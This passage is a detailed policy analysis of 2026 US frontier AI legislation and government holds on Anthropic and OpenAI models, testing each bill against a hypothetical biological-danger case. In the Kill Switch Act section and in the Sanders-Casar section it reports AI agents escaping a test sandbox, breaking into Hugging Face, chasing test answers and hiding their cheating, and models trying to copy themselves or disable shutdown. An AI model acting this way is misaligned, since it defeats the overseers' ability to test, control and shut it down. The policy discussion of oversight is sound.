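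Four House members, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on June 18 (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked what the factual basis for the order was, whether Commerce had tested other models against the same standard, what would restore access, and who would decide. The company Legion Legaltech sued on June 23, arguing among other things that Fable and its outputs are informational materials.

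### How the Anthropic order ended

Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown negotiated with Lutnick and other officials while chief executive Dario Amodei took a hands-off role. In late June the government let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored access on July 1.

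Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the jailbreak more than 99 percent of the time, and CAISI agreed that the company's safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic also promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick's letter set no criteria for doing so and guaranteed no notice, hearing or appeal.

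### The request to OpenAI

On June 24, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company would first offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners. Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy, had asked for the limit, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Altman also spoke that day with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

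Axios' source said the government stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability, and did not mention a specific flaw. OpenAI's own tests were somewhat reassuring. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, found bugs and the building blocks of an attack in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not produce a complete, working attack.

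OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary and cited no legal authority for the request. The preview began on June 26 with 20 partners. OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" their participation with the government, which suggests it was only keeping officials informed. But Quartz (2026) reported that Altman told employees in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer", which is much closer to granting permission.

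The White House cleared the model for general release after technical testing and talks with OpenAI, according to *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026). OpenAI released it on July 9, 13 days after the preview began. Altman said the company had made "many changes" along the way.

OpenAI could lawfully have refused, but it had reason to worry about the consequences. If Sacks's account is right, Anthropic had also received a request first, and the order came after it refused. Kessler later told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the executive order's voluntary path.

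### A de facto licensing scheme

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which had supported the Romney bill, argued in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that the two holds had created "a de facto frontier AI licensing scheme". Dean Ball, who had left the White House by then, called the arrangement an "informal" licensing regime "with no consistent rules", and Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called it a backdoor licensing regime (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*).

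"De facto" partly understates Anthropic's case, because Commerce imposed an actual license requirement for foreign users and only the effect on Americans was de facto. OpenAI never needed a license, though it behaved as if it did. "Scheme" is the least accurate word, because a scheme would have rules about which companies need permission, and the government reportedly had no plans for similar export controls on other models with comparable cyber capabilities.

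| Question | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| What needed permission? | Use by any foreign person | Nothing by law; in practice, each early customer |
| Who granted it? | The Commerce Department | White House offices, with Commerce involved |
| Did it last after release? | Commerce lifted the requirement but may reimpose it | No formal permission existed |
| What triggered the hold? | A reported jailbreak, with no details in the letter | Capability similar to Mythos |
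| What had to stop? | Foreign access; in practice, all access | General release |

The export order closed a service already on the market although its developer had broken no known rule. Most of the licensing proposals would not clearly allow that. In the test case, Commerce could send the same kind of letter on the day testers found the biological danger. Its legal position might even be stronger than in June because, as Just Security explains, its power to send these letters covers activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction.

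But the order would cover only foreigners. Once a developer could verify nationality, it could keep selling access to Americans, including one who wanted to build the weapon. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to consider which of their users were foreign nationals, so a future order might stop much less than this one did. An export order would also do little to restrict published weights, since the rules exempt software that is already widely available.

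### What a statutory license would have added

A published standard for how serious a jailbreak must be to justify a recall would have helped most. Anthropic argued that if one narrow jailbreak was enough, no company could release a frontier model, because no safeguard yet stops every jailbreak. Commerce never publicly stated its threshold. A licensing law could have required the agency to set one in advance and apply it to GPT-5.5 as well. As part of the settlement, Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners began work on a severity scale for jailbreaks, which would have been more useful before the shutdown.

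Anthropic had less than ninety minutes to comply, while Commerce had no deadline for confirming the danger or restoring access. An ordinary license would have set deadlines for both. Commerce could still have acted within hours in an emergency, but it would have had to give Anthropic a prompt hearing afterwards.

In practice, Anthropic could only negotiate, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts Commerce's decisions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act's licensing rules and judicial review provisions. An appeal would have been especially valuable to Anthropic because it was already fighting the Pentagon in court over its supply chain designation, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. A judge could have examined a written finding for political motives.

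A formal process could also have been slower. Anthropic got its models back in 18 days, but under S. 5616 reviewing a prohibited model again could have taken 90 days. A licensing law with long agency deadlines might have kept Fable 5 offline all summer.

### The developers' blueprints

Two of the developers' proposals came out before the holds. OpenAI published its plan on June 2, the day Trump signed the executive order, and Anthropic published its own on June 10.

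OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release, once CAISI had the staff and expertise. CAISI would recommend fixes but would not "approve or block deployments". The developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Outside auditors would also check each large developer every year, and federal law would displace state laws on the same risks.

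OpenAI's plan would give the government some time before a release but no power to stop it, while S. 5616 included a veto but no waiting period. In the test case, CAISI could recommend that the developer close its service, but the developer could refuse and publish its reasons. The plan leaves every release decision to the developer, which fits poorly with OpenAI's request that democratic governments "ultimately determine the rules".

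The most detailed critique came from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Khan (2026) annotated OpenAI's text in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* and argued that the evaluation matters only as much as CAISI's capacity allows, because CAISI cannot block a release and loses its chance to evaluate the model if it is late. Khan also found that many of the duties depend on things that do not yet exist, including accepted measures of loss of control and certified private assessors. Several of the blueprint's provisions depend on the term "severe risk", which it does not define.

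Khan's strongest point is that Congress could displace state laws in a day, but building the federal tests would take years, so for a time neither might be in place. Khan also questioned whether the country needs a new industry of private assessors to watch roughly five frontier developers, when a government team might be faster and more independent. That depends on whether the government can staff such a team, which OpenAI's plan tries to make easier through faster hiring and competitive pay.

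Anthropic's framework would let the government block or reverse the release of models that fail testing. Khan compared the system to the Federal Aviation Administration's. In an accompanying essay, Amodei wrote that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessment finds to present "unacceptable risks", with protections against favoritism. The comparison with aviation suggests approval before release, but the power to block could also be a veto like the one in S. 5616. The power to reverse a release is clearer and would cover the test case if a test done four months after release counts.

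Google was the third leading developer with a blueprint. ARI complained that none of the proposals would require a developer's safety practices to address the risks adequately. This is a fair criticism of OpenAI's plan, but it applies less clearly to Anthropic's, because a government that can block unacceptably risky models is judging whether their safeguards are adequate.

### ARI's minimum conditions

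ARI set out six conditions for any federal law:

- Developers must not write the safety standards alone.
- The standards must be mandatory, with a government authority setting and enforcing them.
- Models must pass a substantive evaluation before release, and evaluation must continue afterwards.
- The law must include a fair, clearly defined procedure to prohibit, restrict or pause a model.
- Independent examiners must verify compliance, with the government doing this itself until a private market develops.
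- Federal law may displace state laws only narrowly, and only if it meets the other conditions.

The third condition amounts to approval before release, since a model that fails could not lawfully go on the market. The fourth would let the government act after release if a developer had violated clear standards or if its model "poses substantial risks to public safety". The second ground would cover the developer in the test case, despite its clean record. The government could also restrict a model rather than withdraw it entirely, closing the service to the public while keeping a hospital's access open.

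ARI set out these conditions for a bill without saying how large a risk must be to count as substantial, how long a pause could last, or which court would hear an appeal. It promised a detailed proposal "in the coming days" as the Senate Commerce Committee prepared to consider legislation.

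## The 2026 bills that allow suspension without a license

Two bills introduced in the House on July 23, 2026, would let companies release any AI model without a permit but allow the government to order a dangerous one off the market. House members introduced them about three weeks after the Commerce Department lifted its order against Anthropic, and by September Senate negotiators were discussing a third bill of this kind. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft also contained emergency powers, but it added them to a permit system.

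### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

The more detailed House bill grew out of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a June 4 discussion draft. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of that draft, a developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. It would also have to hire an auditor to check whether the framework was good enough and whether the developer followed it. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, would license the auditors. Prosecutors could seek fines and injunctions against a developer that broke these rules, but the summary lists no power to stop a model because it is dangerous.

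Seven weeks later Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act*, H.R. 9925 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It kept the draft's published frameworks and licensed auditors, added emergency orders, and dropped the protections for whistleblowers and the $100 million a year for CAISI. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would carry out most of the bill. Its only funding is a fee that covers the cost of registering large developers.

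The bill covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward that total. A developer's other duties depend on its finances over the previous 36 months:

| Tier | Revenue and AI development spending | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
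| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | Publish and follow a risk framework; pay for a yearly compliance audit; register |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Keep a licensed auditor, who assesses whether the safeguards are adequate |

Emergency orders apply to all three tiers, so a small company that trains a very large model could receive one.

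The under secretary may raise the compute and spending thresholds but not lower them. If better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given capability, as MIRI warned in 2024, dangerous capabilities will appear in models below the threshold, and only Congress could extend the law to them.

Registration is the closest the bill comes to licensing developers. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement, which lists its owners, offices and contacts. The bill states no ground on which the under secretary could reject a complete statement, and the penalty for operating without one is only $10,000 a day.

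### Why the bill licenses auditors

The bill lets developers release models without approval, so it relies on outside auditors, called independent verification organizations (IVOs), to inform the government about activities inside the largest companies. The government would license IVOs because a developer that could hire anyone might choose the most lenient firm. Licensing lets the government control the quality of the assessments without making a decision on every model.

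The under secretary must revoke an auditor's license on any of several findings, including that the auditor has lost its independence, that its methods are obsolete, or that models it verified were not safe enough. An auditor can avoid revocation on the last ground by showing that it found the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. The FRONTIER Act contains the kind of express revocation clause that the Supreme Court demanded in *Seatrain*, but the clause applies to auditors, not to the companies they examine.

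An auditor assesses whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is a strange test for a safety law because a very useful model could pass it despite a substantial chance of killing people. Two competent auditors could also disagree widely about how much saved work justifies a small chance of an epidemic.

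The auditor reports to the developer and the government at the same time, at least every six months. The developer has 14 days to describe how it will respond, and the auditor then has seven days to say whether it considers the response adequate. The bill sets fines for a developer that withholds access or misses these steps, but no clear penalty for rejecting the auditor's advice. The under secretary might be able to add one, since the bill calls for rules on when corrective action is mandatory.

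If the auditor determines that a model's safeguards fall short in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce as soon as practicable and within 72 hours. The 72 hours start when the auditor makes that determination, so a hesitant auditor could take weeks to reach it without missing the deadline. The developer chooses the auditor, which gives the auditor a commercial reason to delay. The auditor would also have little to fear from lawsuits, because an injured person would have to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. However, the threat of losing its license gives the auditor a reason not to delay.

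### Emergency orders under section 8

Section 8 lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a developer's work on a frontier model, its release, or its use inside the company. The Secretary must find that the activity presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of the following:

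- help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available
- a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight
- a model that evades the control of its developer or user

An order can cover a model entirely or only certain users, uses or means of access. It can also apply only while a particular safeguard is missing. For example, the Secretary could close a service to the public but leave it open to hospitals.

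The process begins with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination. The Secretary must first give the developer notice and a chance to be heard and to fix the problem, unless the danger is too imminent to allow it. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days, and the Secretary cannot replace it with another unless the facts are materially different.

The Secretary can then issue a final order, which must include a written finding that gives the facts and reasons for it. If the Commerce Department has published relevant test methods, the Secretary must apply them and include the results. This requirement doesn't apply if no methods have been published, which creates a bad incentive not to publish any. Final orders last 90 days, and the Secretary can renew them any number of times, with a new finding based on current facts each time.

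A developer has 10 days after a provisional order to request an expedited hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary must disclose the information behind the order and bears the burden of showing that "adequate evidence" supports it. The bill does not define that phrase, but in federal contracting rules, which use the same standard for suspending contractors, it means only enough information to support a reasonable belief. The Secretary may appoint the hearing officer.

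No court can review a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one, except on a claim that section 8 or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional. After the final order, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which may set the order aside if it is arbitrary, capricious or unlawful. The order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it. If judges treated a hosted model as speech, the weeks without ordinary court review would be hard to reconcile with *Freedman*. The bill does follow that case in putting the burden of proof on the government.

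Every order must state the conditions for ending it, and the Secretary must withdraw it once the developer meets them or the imminent risk has passed. The Secretary has 14 days to decide a developer's request for withdrawal, whereas Anthropic had no such guarantee in June.

Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $10 million per day, and a person who willfully violated an order could go to prison for up to ten years. Unless the Secretary provided otherwise, an order would also apply to retrained versions of the model and to later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not change a few weights and reopen the service under a new name.

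### The test case from October to February

Suppose the FRONTIER Act is fully in force, the developer is in the highest tier, and testers find the biological danger on October 8, 2026. The company's auditor confirms the danger that day. If everyone then used all the time allowed, the dates would be:

- **October 11:** The auditor refers the case. The Secretary immediately serves a provisional order without prior notice, and the developer closes the service.
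- **October 21:** The developer asks for a hearing on the last possible day.
- **November 20:** The Secretary decides against the developer and issues a final order. The developer can now go to court.
- **February 18, 2027:** The final order lapses unless the Secretary renews it.

If the Secretary had not issued a final order by November 25, the provisional order would have lapsed and the service could have reopened.

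The government could therefore close the service three days after the discovery, even though the developer had done nothing wrong. S. 5616 would have left it running. But the result depends on the developer's size, because only developers in the highest tier need a licensed auditor. Below that tier, nobody has a duty to refer the danger to the Secretary. The duty to report critical safety incidents covers stolen weights, actual harm, loss of control and certain deception by the model, but not a dangerous capability discovered by testers. The quarterly risk reports that large developers must file cover only internal use. The Secretary could still act, but only after learning of the danger from someone who reported it voluntarily.

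The developer's best ground for a challenge is the word "imminent". The developer could argue that nobody is known to be planning an attack, and that a danger is imminent only when harm is about to happen. The Secretary would reply that the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and that the risk is present even without a planned attack because anyone can ask the model for help today. The Secretary probably has the better argument, because courts normally follow a statute's own definition. A judge might still worry that this reading makes "imminent" almost redundant, since most risks that exist at all are present ones.

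The Secretary would also need evidence that the model's help is not publicly available and could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Information does not count against a model if people can find something substantially similar from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. A developer therefore could not use this exclusion just by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same instructions. Leaving other AI models out of the comparison avoids a problem in S. 5616, where the baseline would have risen as smaller models improved.

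If the developer had published the weights, the order would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly works with them to distribute the model. It would probably not bind someone who had already downloaded a copy and was running it independently.

### The clause that makes section 8 exclusive

Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Any other order on that ground would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue over it.

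The exclusivity clause looks like a response to the June order against Anthropic, but it might not have prevented that order. The clause applies only when the government relies on imminent catastrophic risk. According to Anthropic, the jailbreak exposed a few minor software flaws, which is very weak evidence of a coming catastrophe. Commerce could have called the problem an ordinary national security concern and used export law instead. The government could therefore avoid deadlines, hearings and court review for lesser dangers while still facing them for the gravest ones. A better clause would apply whenever an agency restricts a frontier model because of the model's capabilities.

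Section 8 would not have given Anthropic a prompt hearing either. Its models were offline for 18 days, and a provisional order can last up to 45. Anthropic would have received a written basis for the order and conditions for ending it, but it might have settled with the government before the hearing.

### The Hugging Face breach and the AI Kill Switch Act

In July 2026, during one of OpenAI's internal tests of hacking skills, AI agents running on two of its models escaped a sealed-off computing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models. One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026). OpenAI's early explanation, according to Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill*, was that the models were trying to get the answer sheets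 for the test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that the attack seemed to have more to do with learning how the test's scoring program worked, and that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part.

Two days after OpenAI disclosed its role, Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), H.R. 9917. The bill's drafting stamp is dated July 13, more than a week before the disclosure, so they did not write it in response. In late June, Moran had introduced a separate bill on reporting AI incidents, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026).

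The Department of Homeland Security would require covered companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off all users or particular accounts, and shut the system down. When writing these rules, the department would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability, or moving customers to an earlier version. Companies would have 15 days to report a covered incident. After an incident, the department could order any proportionate action, including a shutdown, and the company would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records for investigators.

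The bill lists these covered incidents:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut down the system
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage
- a system hiding its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

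The department can issue orders only after one of these incidents has occurred. ARI's president, Brad Carson, praised the bill for letting the government act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm", but that phrase resembles the bill's wording for the company's graduated shutdown plan, not for the department's orders.

This makes the bill a poor fit for the test case. On October 8 nobody has died, and a model that answers a user's question about a pathogen is following the user's instructions, not escaping control. The department would probably have to wait until an attack had killed ten people, and might then have to argue about whether the deaths resulted from the model's conduct or the attacker's.

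The definition may not cover the Hugging Face breach, which gave the bill its publicity, because it excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing" and the agents attacked during a test. The government could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents left the sandbox, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment". But the bill does not define "other structured testing". Lieu's office said the bill would address both the breach and the government's awkward use of export law against Anthropic. The Anthropic case, however, involved a reported weakness in its models' safeguards, and none of the deaths, large losses or loss of control that would have allowed an order under this bill.

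Another problem is the revenue test, which covers a company only if it earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If "such technology" means the particular model, a model released in June 2026 would have earned nothing in 2025 and would be exempt during its first months on sale. A court might count a company's earlier models as the same technology, and the department could fix the problem when it updates the definition by rule. The test also leaves out a company that only publishes weights, since a covered company must offer access through a hosted service or something similar.

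A company could ask the department to reconsider an order within 48 hours, and if the department did not respond for five days, that would count as a refusal. The company could also go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. This would give companies a faster route to a judge than section 8 does. But shutdown orders would have no expiry date, which is a serious omission. Defying one could cost a company $20 million a day.

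Semafor also questioned whether a kill switch would work, since developers and testers have already observed models trying to copy themselves, hide their motives or disable the switch. A shutdown order can close a service on the company's machines, but it cannot stop a copy already running elsewhere. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raised the concern that a successful shutdown could disrupt businesses that rely on the model. Moving customers to an earlier version would reduce that harm if that version does not have the same problem.

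### The Senate draft of September 2026

Three senators were negotiating a frontier AI bill in September: Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, the lead Democrat in the talks. They had not published a draft, so most of what outsiders knew about the bill's contents came from anonymous sources.

Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, published on September 11, cited two Senate aides who described a "duty of care" that would require developers to design products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. One of the aides and another source said the negotiators wanted the government to be able to block the release of models it considered unsafe. A few days later, Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), citing an aide and a lobbyist, reported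 that the Secretary of Commerce could also demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test models.

On the record, the senators committed to much less. Cruz wrote that he was working on catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats". Klobuchar said developers should have to work with government experts to test models.

The reports do not specify whether the government would have to persuade a judge before blocking a model, as under Anthropic's draft bill, or could block it first and leave the company to sue. Requiring a judge's approval first would protect developers better and fit *Freedman*, but it would be slower. It was also unclear whether the government could still block a model after its release. If it could not, the duty of care might still cover the test case, because a developer that keeps selling access after learning of the danger can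 hardly claim to be taking reasonable precautions. But Reuters could not determine what would count as reasonable.

Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*) reported on September 10 that the senators might introduce the bill the following week, but they did not. By September 29 the talks were at a standstill, and Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*) that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election.

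Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to* briefly summarizes a Punchbowl report in which unnamed sources said the agreement stalled over disagreements with Anthropic, which objected to giving Commerce an ongoing power to seek or impose injunctions. This is second-hand evidence from people with a stake in the talks. If it is accurate, the dispute was over something close to the power the government would need in the test case. President Trump was another obstacle. He said in mid-September that existing laws were adequate, which suggested that he would not sign a new one.

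### Stopping dangerous models without approving the others

The main advantage of this design is that it delays only the models the government stops. Suppose companies release 20 frontier models a year and one of them later proves dangerous. A 90-day license review for every model would add up to

20 × 90 = 1,800 model-days of delay.

The delay might be worthwhile if the review caught the dangerous model. But if the review missed the danger, as in the test case, the government would have delayed 19 safe models and would still need a way to stop the dangerous one after release. Suspending a license would then have much the same effect as issuing an emergency order.

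The design also leaves officials less room for favoritism. A licensing agency can hurt a company by doing nothing, because the company has to wait for approval. Under section 8, a model stays on the market if officials do nothing, and an official who wants to stop it has to give reasons. A new company would not need a reputation or a large legal staff to get its first model approved, a need that was one of the main worries about the Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft.

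But a dangerous model would also stay on sale if the government did not act. The FRONTIER Act puts the burden of proof on the government, so models whose safety is uncertain would stay on sale too. The government would have to make its case with information that mostly belongs to the developer, and it would have a licensed auditor's help only at the largest companies.

Waiting until after release also makes the decision harder. A model that has been on sale for four months has customers, possibly including hospitals or power companies, and an official who could comfortably have refused a license before release might hesitate to cut them off. If the developer has published the weights, an emergency order may have almost no effect by the time the government has its evidence. The case for licensing is therefore strongest for open releases of very capable models and for dangers that good tests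 would catch beforehand, and weaker for hosted models whose dangers nobody could have found before release.

Section 8 could in principle apply to some of these models before release, because it covers development and internal use. The government would still need to know about the danger, but the bill requires neither a government test nor a waiting period before release.

### The dispute over state laws

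All these bills except the Kill Switch Act would also override some state AI laws. Supporters of a single federal standard argue that companies should not have to follow different rules in each state for the same model. Opponents worry about giving up working state laws in exchange for federal protections that may be weaker or may take years to set up.

The Great American AI Act would have barred state laws that specifically target the development of AI models, but only for three years. The FRONTIER Act's restriction on the states has no expiry date, but it covers fewer subjects: public disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits, and incident reports. The act would keep state laws that protect children, govern the use of AI, or apply to businesses generally.

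The FRONTIER Act's wording is also unclear. It bars states from adopting or enforcing requirements that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in those areas. California could argue that SB 53 imposes nothing new, since the law predates the bill. But the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the FRONTIER Act names SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. If the sponsors want the bill to cover these laws, they should write that into its text, because a court may give a summary little weight.

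The timing would leave a gap between state and federal rules. The ban on state rules would take effect at once, while large developers would have at least a year before they had to publish federal risk frameworks. The licensed audits would start at least a year after the under secretary licensed the first auditor able to do them. Khan had warned of the same problem in OpenAI's plan. Congress could avoid it by leaving each state rule in force until its federal replacement began.

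The FRONTIER Act would give the states some enforcement power in return. State attorneys general could choose to receive incident reports and audit findings, and could sue developers that broke the federal rules on disclosure and audits. They could not enforce an emergency order.

The bill would also stop states from licensing frontier models, at least when the aim is to prevent catastrophes, because the audit category includes any requirement to obtain "approval" before developing or releasing a model. It might not stop a state from passing an emergency shutdown law, because a shutdown order is not a disclosure rule, an audit or an incident report, and section 8 excludes only other federal powers. A developer could still argue that such a law conflicted with the federal system, particularly if the Secretary of Commerce had reviewed the same model and decided not to act.

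The Senate draft would also block state enforcement for certain risks, such as helping someone design nuclear or biological weapons, according to the two aides who spoke to Reuters. These are the risks over which a state would most want the power to stop a model. If the bill blocked state enforcement for them and let the federal government block models only before release, the developer in the test case could keep its service running unless the duty of care required it to stop.

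## The return of licensing bills in autumn 2026

On September 3, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence and require federal approval for other advanced AI. They introduced it on September 23. On October 1, Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, released a plan to require every AI company to obtain a federal charter. The July House bills did not require companies to get permission before releasing models. None of the Senate's licensing frameworks from 2023 and 2024 had led to a bill that kept the licensing requirement, so the Sanders-Casar bill took the idea further in Congress.

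### What the bill would ban

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence in two ways. A system qualifies if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or if someone could easily modify it to do so. It also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government. The bill would permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying such a system.

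The first definition is broader than the usual one. According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), "superintelligence" generally refers to AI that would surpass artificial general intelligence, which would equal human reasoning. The summary's wording would ban artificial general intelligence as well as superintelligence. It also does not specify whether the comparison is with an average person or an expert, or how many tasks count as a broad range. A prosecutor could argue that some chatbots on sale already match an average person at enough kinds of writing, mathematics and programming.

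The sponsors' press release of September 23, which appears in the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, uses a narrower definition, under which a system has to exceed human performance across most domains. The difference would matter to an executive facing prison, because a criminal law has to give people fair notice of what it forbids, and a court could find the broader wording too vague. The safest fix would be to name the tests that a system has to pass before it counts as superintelligent.

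The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", and this ban would matter sooner. Roll Call's examples are the ability to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Uplift means making someone better at a task than they would be without the model. In the press release, Casar also named AI's ability to develop new AI in place of humans.

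Helping to design a biological weapon is a good reason to take a model off the market, but the ability to deceive people is a much weaker one, because every capable chatbot might have it. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide their cheating, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), and some of them ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers were already using. A ban on any model that can deceive people would be so broad that officials would have to choose which models to act against. Stuart Russell's 2023 proposal to recall any system that broke the rules had the same problem.

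### The pause and the new department

The bill would create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, advised by a board of experts. Companies would have to stop developing advanced AI until the department was running and had established safety rules and a process for reviewing models. Casar said the pause would not cover all AI systems. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* says the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot.

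The pause would last until the government set up its own system, and the one-page summary gives no deadline for that. The department would have to hire experts, write rules and probably defend them in court. Officials who wanted a long pause could work slowly, while those who opposed the law could end the pause early by writing weak rules. The second outcome would be more likely under President Trump, because he would nominate the department's first secretary.

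Once the rules were in place, companies would have to submit a plan to the department before developing an advanced model and get final approval before releasing it to the public, Roll Call reports. Tom's Guide describes both the approval before deployment and an authorization to develop or distribute models that meet certain technical requirements.

The approval applies to a model, while at least one authorization seems to apply to the company, since Tom's Guide says a company could lose its "authorization to operate". Together they would let the department refuse one model without shutting down its developer. They would also cover training, which Brad Smith of Microsoft mostly wanted to leave out of licensing in 2023.

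### How a company could lose its permission

Tom's Guide lists loss of authorization among the bill's penalties, along with prison terms and forfeiture of intellectual property and other assets connected with a violation. This suggests that a company would lose its authorization for breaking the law, not because its model turned out to be dangerous.

The department could also order a potentially dangerous system disconnected from the internet, modified or disabled. Separating this power from punishment is sensible, because the government could stop a model at once and decide later whether to punish its developer. An express power to revoke authorization would answer the objection from *Seatrain*.

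"Potentially dangerous" is a low standard if the bill's wording is similar. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would have to find an imminent catastrophic risk and offer a prompt hearing. Sanders and Casar's summary mentions neither a standard of evidence nor a hearing. If the statute provided no hearing, a developer could still demand one under the Fifth Amendment, but a court would have to decide when it was due, and it would be better for Congress to set that date in the statute.

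The penalties are the harshest in any of the federal proposals. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Tom's Guide reports that this would apply to certain company decision-makers and to people outside the company who recklessly violated the law. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as legal action to permanently dissolve the company.

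Forfeiture matters because a dissolved company's creditors usually want to sell whatever is valuable, and an AI developer's most valuable property may be the weights of the model that led to its dissolution. Unless the government took the weights, another company might buy them and restart the service.

### The test case under the Sanders-Casar bill

Suppose the department is operating and has approved the developer's model, which goes on sale in June. In October, testers discover that the model gives usable help with a biological weapon. The department could order the developer to take it offline that day, without having to show that anyone had lied or skipped a test.

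The model would probably also fall under the ban on precursor characteristics, although the developer could dispute whether the model's help counts as uplift. A test for uplift needs a baseline, such as what a person could do with a library and a search engine. If the help went beyond that baseline, the department's earlier approval would be a poor defense, since an agency normally cannot permit what a statute forbids.

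The developer might not lose the model permanently. The department could order a modification, which the Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft might have discouraged. The sponsors expect the department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, but the department would still need a quick way to let the corrected model back on the market.

The executives would have little reason to fear prison for their conduct in the four months before the discovery, because relying on honest tests that found nothing is not reckless. The risk of prison would become serious if they kept selling access after the discovery.

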